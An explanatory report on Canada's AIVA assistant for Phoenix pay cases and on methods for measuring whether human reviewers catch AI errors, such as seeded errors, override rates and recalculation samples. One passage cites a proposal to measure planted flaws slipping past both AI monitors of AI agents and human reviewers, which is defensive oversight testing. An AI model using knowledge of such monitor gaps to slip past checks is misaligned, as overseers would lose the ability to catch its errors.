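The prototype appears to have become the Artificial Intelligence Virtual Assistant (AIVA), which advisers began using in the summer of 2024. Its purpose has changed. In the August 2024 assessment, the department planned to use it on various types of cases more than a year old, starting with acting pay. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025), a quarterly progress report, instead describes a plan to automate the processing of new, simple cases so that advisers can work on complex ones.

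In June 2025, *PSPC using an AI bot named 'Ava' to help clear Phoenix pay* (Glass, 2025) reported that the government wanted the assistant to clear 160,000 cases over 15 months. The work started slowly. At an October briefing transcribed in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025), associate deputy minister Alex Benay put progress at about 6% by late September, which would be roughly 9,600 cases.

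Benay added that five types of work, including membership fees, had since gone live and would cover about 50,000 more cases a year. Four more types, covering another 80,000, were due by the end of December. By March 2026 the department was reporting 83%, but it had changed what it counted.

| Reported in | Progress | What the department counted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 briefing | 6% of 160,000 | Cases processed partly or completely with AI and automation |
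| Progress report for summer 2025 | 14.38% of the June 2026 target | Capacity built for AIVA, which was meant to support 160,000 transactions |
| March 2026 briefing | 83% of 134,000 | Automation capacity built to close or partially close cases |

The jump from 6% to 83% therefore doesn't mean that the assistant processed 83% of its target. Benay told the March audience that the new capacity would go live in June, so the assistant may so far have handled far fewer than the 111,000 cases it could handle.

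The phrase "close or partially close" also leaves it unclear whether an adviser reviews every case. A case that software partially closes still needs an adviser, but one that it closes completely might not. In 2024 the department promised that advisers would decide each case, but that promise concerned a tool for cases more than a year old, and it's unclear whether it extends to new, simple ones. When someone in the March audience asked whether humans were involved in AI decisions, an official answered only about the AI built into Dayforce. Benay declined to add anything.

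The department does publish new assessments for some tools. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) announces one for the Compensation Virtual Assistant, which searches pay policies and summarizes them with links to the original documents. This tool is separate from AIVA, despite the similar name, and its assessment doesn't update AIVA's.

### Why the dashboard's "automation" is a different figure

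The Pay Centre's public dashboard divides processed transactions into manual and automated ones. It lists 25,000 of the 104,000 transactions processed between February 26 and March 25, 2026, as automated. It does not attribute these to the AI assistant. The Pay Centre also uses bulk processing and has a project to automate enrollment in benefits.

The automated share of transactions fell from 26% in the six reporting periods up to late September 2025 to 20% in the next six, which is another reason for caution. If the dashboard counted the assistant's work as automated, launching five new work types should have raised the share, unless other automation shrank at the same time. The dashboard may also count a case as manual whenever an adviser finishes it. Either way, the share does not measure how carefully advisers check the assistant's work.

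### Auditors, unions and staff

The Auditor General, who audits the government for parliament, told the Standing Committee on Public Accounts (2026) in May that progress on the overall backlog had been limited. In September 2025, more than 233,000 transactions remained unresolved, affecting over 133,000 public servants, about half of those the Pay Centre serves. She warned that errors left in Phoenix could end up in Dayforce. She also found slow progress in simplifying the pay rules, so advisers still have to check recommendations against complicated rules.

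Her overall conclusion was more favorable. According to the department, she found that the government was managing the replacement project in a way that would deliver accurate pay on time. The department accepted her three recommendations, which covered the backlog, service standards and cost estimates. None of them concerns the AI assistant, so her audit shouldn't count as an endorsement or a criticism of it.

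The unions' views on the assistant are hard to find in these documents. The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, which represents many federal professionals, published a report on ten years of Phoenix. In a reply prepared for the May hearing, the department acknowledged that some employees still had pay problems and credited technology with speeding up complex cases. The department had promised in the 2024 assessment to consult unions about the assistant, but it didn't describe what they said.

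Staff were blunter at the October 2025 briefing. One participant claimed in a question that processing errors were growing because advisers focused more on productivity than on quality. Another wrote that advisers often closed cases without correcting anything. The questions were anonymous and came with no evidence, so they don't show how common either problem is.

Benay responded to the first complaint by saying that his numbers showed things improving, and he asked the questioner to send him data. Most of the numbers he cited described the size and age of the backlog. The backlog could shrink even if the complaint were true, because closing a case without fixing it also shortens the queue. Christiane Fox, a senior official on the panel, responded more directly, saying that productivity must not get in the way of accuracy.

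### What the public record shows about review quality

The department's assessments, progress reports and briefings give no override rate, catch rate or error rate for AI-assisted cases. They also omit how long advisers spend on each recommendation and how often they open the underlying records. The documents describe advisers' right to reject a recommendation, but the public can't tell from them how often advisers use it or whether they use it on the right cases.

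The department has reasons for confidence. Its advisers are pay specialists, and Benay told Glass that they had spent a year training the assistant. This experience should help them recognize violations of pay rules. Advisers can see the assistant's steps, and their transactions still go through the checks that existed before it. The department also set up an advisory ethics board, described in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay*, and released its *GBA Plus Analysis Report* on how the assistant might affect different groups of people. These are good conditions for review, but none of them measures whether advisers find errors.

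The evidence the department cites most often is pay accuracy, which rose from 98.1% to 98.4% in 2025 and reached 98.8% in a pay run shortly before the March 2026 briefing. But this figure covers the whole payroll, and the assistant is used for only a small part of it. Suppose all 9,600 cases from the first months involved the assistant and 5% of them ended in a wrong payment. Even if all 480 mistakes affected the same pay run, accuracy across the roughly 430,000 people on the payroll would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points, which other improvements could easily hide.

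It is also unclear what the department counts as accurate. Benay mentioned a department where 8,800 leave transactions had waited more than four months for a manager's approval, so employees on unpaid leave kept getting paid. If the measure compares pay only with what is already in the system, those overpayments would count as accurate.

Comparing similar cases handled with and without the assistant would be much more informative. In another project, the department is moving some advisers from the Pay Centre back into individual departments and intends to compare the results by productivity and quality. It could report the same two measures for AI-assisted cases, along with the overrides it promised to log.

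## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

If Canada published the overrides it promised to log, outsiders would learn how often pay advisers disagree with the AI, but not whether they do so in the right cases. An ordinary approval log contains even less information. It records which account was used to approve a decision, and when, so outsiders can't tell from it whether anyone reviewed the decision carefully.

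A manager can approve or reject job candidates without meaningfully reviewing them. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports in *Meaningful human involvement* that most employers it dealt with believed their managers made the hiring decisions and used automated scores only as support. In one case study, a manager had been trained to review every score, but in practice he concentrated on candidates the software had rated green and glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as automated decisions, even though a manager entered them.

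*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a range of ways to check oversight, from checklists to experiments. A checklist might confirm that the reviewer has had training and that the system has a stop button. An employer could pass both checks even if its reviewer missed every error. Experiments give much better evidence, but they require someone who knows how to run them.

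### Override rates

Suppose a reviewer changes 4 of 400 proposals, an override rate of 1%. Whether that is good depends on how many proposals were wrong and which ones she changed.

| Wrong proposals | Proposals she changed | Wrong ones among those | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (1%) | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 4 (1%) | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 (5%) | 4 | 4 | 20% |

A reviewer who changes 1% of payroll proposals has caught every error if those are the only wrong ones. If 5% of proposals are wrong, she has caught at most a fifth of the errors. The share of errors she catches can't exceed her override rate divided by the error rate, which the log doesn't contain.

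A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point and recommends that organizations also examine individual cases. A reviewer with a 5% override target could meet it by rejecting sound proposals. Trends are just as ambiguous, since a fall from 2% to 0.5% after a software update could mean that the tool improved or that reviewers stopped checking.

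An override rate of zero can be evidence that a reviewer is missing errors. If the tool gets 2% of proposals wrong, the chance that a batch of 400 contains no errors is about 0.03%, so a reviewer who changed nothing almost certainly missed something. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the UK data protection regulator wanted risk reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

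In its *Human review* guidance, the regulator also asks organizations to log the reason for each override. A reason such as "Letter gives March 1" is useful, unlike "looked wrong," because a colleague can check it later.

### Time per item

Very short review times are good evidence of a problem, because nobody can open a timesheet and compare it with a proposal in two seconds. The main exception is a reviewer who checks related changes together and then approves them in quick succession, so the software should let her record them as a group.

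Long review times are much weaker evidence than short ones when judging whether a reviewer checked a proposal. Five minutes on one proposal could mean that she phoned a supervisor about it or that she went to get coffee. If her employer sets a two-minute minimum, she can meet it by leaving the screen open.

An average review time doesn't show how a reviewer divided her time. A reviewer who averages 36 seconds over 400 proposals might have spent 36 seconds on each, or 5 seconds on 380 of them and more than 10 minutes on each of the other 20. The second pattern may be far better if she picked the right 20. An employer should look at how review times vary and whether the reviewer spent longer on high-liability actions.

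The average review time reflects the employer's workload decisions, because assigning 400 proposals to a four-hour shift leaves an average of 36 seconds for each. The ICO expects organizations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, and the review log is a simple way to check whether they have.

### Airport screening's test images

Measuring the catch rate directly requires knowing which items are wrong. One way to do this is to seed errors, which means placing known mistakes among the review items and removing them before payment. Airports have done something similar for decades, since a screener may work for years without seeing a bomb. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, then records how many the screener finds. EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum score to take remedial training and pass a test before they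 return to work.

Screeners at one European airport found 88% of these test images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). That figure probably overstates the share of real threats they would find. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged 34% unrealistic, either because the threat looked badly placed in the image or because no terrorist would have put it there. One example was a gun on top of a small purse. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on the test images also tend to do well in a separate certification test.

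Test images may also make people better at finding real threats. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a T among L-shaped figures when only one screen in ten contained a T. Half of the students saw 50 extra screens with a known T scattered among 250 real ones, with feedback on each. The other half saw their extra screens in one block. Both groups found significantly more of the real targets than they did without the extra screens, and false alarms stayed rare.

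The students also took longer to decide that a screen had no target, 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. A later experiment in the same paper tracked people's eyes and found that the inserted targets led them to look in better places but did not change how many items they inspected. Review time alone would not show this improvement, and a longer time does not necessarily mean that a reviewer searched more thoroughly.

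The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the inserted ones, so a payroll test that used only mistyped hourly rates would probably do little to help reviewers notice wrong start dates. The improvement seemed to come from making targets feel more common, not from the feedback itself. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe earlier experiments in which people missed more rare targets when they received feedback on every answer, apparently because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find.

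Other results are less favorable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case, a demanding comparison because a second reader costs far more than a few test cases. I would treat seeded errors in payroll as a way to measure reviewers, and any improvement in their work as a bonus.

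### Running a seeded-error test in payroll

A test could work as follows:

1. Someone outside the review team collects real mistakes from past pay runs, such as a raise with the wrong start date, and writes down the correct answer to each.
2. She copies a few genuine proposals from the current run and changes one detail in each copy. The genuine proposals wait in a separate queue.
3. The software places the altered copies at random among the 400 proposals, with a marker that the reviewer can't see. The number should vary around an average of two per run, or the reviewer can relax after finding the second.
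4. The reviewer works as usual. Once she has decided on an altered copy, the screen tells her that it was a test, before she contacts HR or the worker about it.
5. The screen shows her the genuine proposal, and she decides on that as well.
6. The tester records what she caught, by type of error, and how many sound proposals she rejected. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

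The greatest danger is paying one of the false test items. Building the payment file only from the queue of genuine proposals is safer than deleting the test items at the end, which someone may forget to do. The release program should also reject any file that contains a test marker. Before release, someone other than the reviewer should confirm that the number of test items removed equals the number inserted, and that the payment total matches the genuine decisions. If either check fails, the file should be held.

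The same barrier has to protect payslips, tax reports, automatic messages to workers and any data the vendor uses to improve its model. To test whether reviewers catch a mistake in an HR record, the software should show them an altered copy and leave the real record unchanged.

Some actions are too risky for a live test. For example, a reviewer who properly checked a false change of bank details would phone a worker about a request the worker never made. The employer can test such cases on a copy of an old pay run instead. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a similar hospital exercise, in which staff looked for planted medication errors and hazards away from real patients. They typically handled 6 of 8 correctly, but only 55% noticed a documented allergy. People usually know that a simulation is a test, so they may be more careful than in their routine work.

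All of this tests only the reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies whose AI agents are monitored by other AI measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The payroll equivalent is to plant errors in a copy of the timesheets. If the software flags 12 of 20 errors and the reviewer stops 6 of those, her catch rate is 50%, but the whole process has caught only 30%.

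### What 8 out of 20 means

Suppose a reviewer catches 8 of 20 seeded errors. Her measured catch rate is 40%, but with so few items she could have been lucky or unlucky. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval that works reasonably well for small samples. With p as the measured rate, n as the number of seeded errors and z = 1.96, the limits are:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

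If a reviewer catches 8 of 20 errors (p = 0.4, n = 20), the 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate is (0.496 ± 0.235) / 1.192, or about 22% to 61%. The reviewer may therefore be missing anywhere from about 39% to 78% of errors.

A colleague who catches 12 of 20 looks much better, but her interval runs from 39% to 78%, and a gap of this size could easily be chance. If a reviewer catches 80 of 200, the interval narrows to between 33% and 47%. One reviewer would need almost four years to see 200 seeded errors at two per fortnightly run. Ten reviewers would together see 200 in 20 weeks, but the result would measure the group's catch rate rather than each reviewer's.

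The employer could get a result sooner by seeding 20 errors in one run, but that would raise the share of wrong proposals from 2% to almost 7% and probably make the reviewer more alert than usual. The mammography study that measured misses in normal clinical work, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), avoided this problem. It spread 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases over nine months so that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily work.

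The catch rate can also help interpret the override rate. Suppose the reviewer stopped 32 genuine errors during the ten runs in which she caught 40% of the seeded ones. If both kinds were equally hard to find, there were about 32 / 0.4 = 80 genuine errors, and 48 got through. But the catch rate could be anywhere from 22% to 61%, so the total could be anywhere from about 52 to 146. If the seeded errors were easier to find than the genuine ones, as the airport images probably are, even more got through.

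### Recalculating approved items

Unlike seeded errors, recalculation measures how many mistakes remain in the pay the employer has approved. A person who has not seen the approved amounts takes a random sample of payments and works out each amount from the original documents.

Canada's Auditor General checks federal pay by recalculating basic and acting pay for selected periods and tracing it to letters of offer, acting requests and collective agreements (*Independent Auditor's Report*, 2025). The Auditor General's *Commentary on the 2024–2025 Financial Audits* (2025) reports an error for 29% of the employees sampled in the year to March 2025. About two thirds of the errors came from data entry and the rest from delays in processing changes, rather than from miscalculation by the Phoenix pay system, so the auditors probably needed the original documents to find them.

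The government's own accuracy figure, 98.1% before it rose during 2025, may not contradict this. If 1.9% of employees received the wrong pay in each of 26 runs, and the errors fell on people at random, 39% would have at least one wrong payment in a year. An employer that publishes an accuracy rate should therefore say whether it counts payments or people. (The audit covered pay in general and did not examine the AI assistant.)

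How many items to recalculate depends on the error rate the employer wants to rule out. If a fraction p of approved items is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If the sample contains no errors, the employer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p. The last column of the table shows the sample size needed to support the same claim if the sample contains one error.

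| Error rate to rule out | Items needed, no errors found | Time at 5 minutes each | Items needed, one error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 12 hours | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 50 hours | 947 |

An employer could check 50 items in each of six runs and reach 300 in a quarter. It has to choose the sample size in advance, because continuing until the results look good makes the stated confidence level wrong. The result applies only to the group of items the employer sampled from. If it finds no errors in a sample of approved AI proposals, it has learned nothing about payslips that the software never flagged. Rare actions, such as changes of bank details, may barely appear in the sample.

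An error-free sample doesn't prove that the reviewer is checking anything. The PCAOB warns auditors not to infer that a control works merely because they found no misstatements in the accounts. If a tool gets 0.5% of its proposals wrong and the reviewer approves everything unread, a sample of 299 will still contain no errors 22% of the time. An employer needs to recalculate pay to learn whether it is right, and to seed errors to learn whether the reviewer would notice them.

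### Counting later corrections

Most employers already record corrections to past pay, so this evidence is easy to obtain. Each correction marks a mistake that got through, and tracing it back to the original approval can show why. But the count includes only mistakes that somebody has found and fixed. In the Canadian audit, 21% of sampled employees still needed a correction at the end of the fiscal year. They made up nearly three quarters of the employees with an error, so a count of completed corrections would have missed most of the problem.

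The delay also makes recent pay runs look better than old ones, because people have had less time to find the errors in them. A fair comparison would count the errors found within the same period after each run, such as 90 days. Even then, a rise in the count may reflect better detection. An employer that starts recalculating samples will find more errors in the first months of doing so, even if its reviewers have improved.

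Reviewers aren't responsible for every error that is later corrected. If HR entered the wrong start date for a raise and the reviewer had no access to the raise letter, the correction is evidence about HR and the review screen, and it would be a mistake to count it against the reviewer.

### Workers as the last check

A worker knows things a reviewer can't see on a screen, such as whether she stayed late on Thursday, but she can use that knowledge to catch errors only if her payslip is detailed enough. If the software deletes her six hours of overtime, a payslip showing only "gross pay $2,000" looks normal, while one showing "80 ordinary hours at $25, 0 overtime hours" reveals the mistake. US federal law requires employers to keep records of hours and pay but doesn't require them to issue payslips. California requires itemized payslips.

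For common errors to be visible, a payslip should show:

- the hours at each rate, including a zero where there was no overtime;
- the hourly rate and the date it took effect;
- any time the software deducted automatically, such as "3 hours of meal breaks";
- each correction on its own line, with the reason and the period it covers;
- whom to contact about a mistake, and by when.

If the worker disputes an amount, the complaint should go to someone who did not approve it. The original approver may want to defend her decision, and she may repeat the reasoning that misled her. *Just AI Governance* likewise says organizations should verify that a different person examines each appeal afresh. A different reviewer isn't enough if that person sees the same screen. In the Cigna case, a second company doctor upheld the denial of the blood test before an independent reviewer overturned it.

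The person handling the dispute needs the timesheet, the contract, the worker's account of what happened, and the authority to order a payment. She should work out the amount before reading the AI's explanation. If the worker is right, she should also look for others with the same problem, since a colleague on the next shift may have lost the same overtime without noticing. In a small business, where the owner may have approved the pay and be the only person available, an outside accountant could handle disputes. Legal rights to human review may require an arrangement like this, but it is useful even where they don't apply.

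Complaints are a poor measure of how often pay is wrong. *Just AI Governance* notes that people may stay silent because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences. A warehouse may have no complaints because its pay is accurate or because its manager intimidates workers. If recalculation finds that 3% of workers are underpaid, their silence suggests that they are intimidated or can't spot the error on their payslips.

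Workers are also less likely to report an overpayment than an underpayment, because they would lose money by reporting it. In the backdated raise example, a line reading "back pay, raise effective February 1" would let the worker see that she had been overpaid by $320, but she might well say nothing.

Published figures on how much more often workers report underpayments than overpayments are hard to find, but an invented example shows how the difference could mislead an employer. If an employer makes 100 underpayments and 100 overpayments in a year, and workers report 60% of the underpayments and 10% of the overpayments, it gets 70 complaints, 60 of them about underpayment. The employer might conclude that its software tends to underpay people and adjust the software in their favor, which would create more overpayments to recover. In March 2025, Canada's Pay Centre was still trying to collect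 more than $472 million in overpayments, 48% of it at least five years old.

An employer could encourage workers to report overpayments by promising that they can repay in small installments and won't be disciplined for honest mistakes. It will still need to check a random sample of payments to find out whether it overpays or underpays more often.

### Does monitoring punish careful reviewers?

Reviewers have good reasons to dislike checking proposals closely. If a manager sees only how many items each person finishes per hour, a reviewer who opens the raise letters will look slow. If she rejects a proposal that turns out to be right, she has delayed someone's pay, and the delay is recorded in the log. Agreeing with the software may then be safest for her career, as it was for the clerks in Poland's job centers.

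Ranking reviewers by speed can penalize careful ones, but measuring their catch rate doesn't. A test seeded with known errors may be the only measure on which a careful reviewer does well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overriding a system should not hurt a reviewer's career under a throughput metric, and that organizations should check a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. If they check only overrides, only reviewers who disagree with the system have to explain their decisions.

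Privacy is a harder problem. Software that records every click, or a camera pointed at the reviewer, would reveal when she took a break or seemed distracted. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people improved their overall detection but did not remove the extra difficulty of finding rare targets. Wrong payroll proposals are rare, so cameras would intrude on the reviewer without removing that difficulty. A seeded test needs only her decisions on the test items, and a recalculation needs no information about her.

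Some reviewers will still feel that their employer is trying to trick them. The employer should tell them beforehand that test items exist, what it will record and who will see the results, but it can reasonably keep secret which items are tests. Reviewers or their union could help choose the errors, which would probably make the errors more realistic too. The tests also take up reviewers' time. If each run includes two false items that take five minutes each to investigate, they add about ten minutes per run, and the employer should reduce the workload to match.

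It would be unfair to discipline a reviewer for catching 8 of 20 errors, because that result is compatible with a true catch rate of 60%. Airports do act on individual scores, but under EU rules the consequence is training and another test. Employers could do the same for payroll reviewers, and act more firmly when a reviewer keeps approving obvious errors despite having the time and records to find them.

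If the whole team scores low, the employer is more likely to be at fault. To test whether reviewers have too little time, it can give them 100 proposals per run instead of 400 for several runs, with the same mix of seeded errors. If they catch a much larger share of the errors, they were short of time. Otherwise, the employer can next check whether they can open the timesheets and letters they would need.
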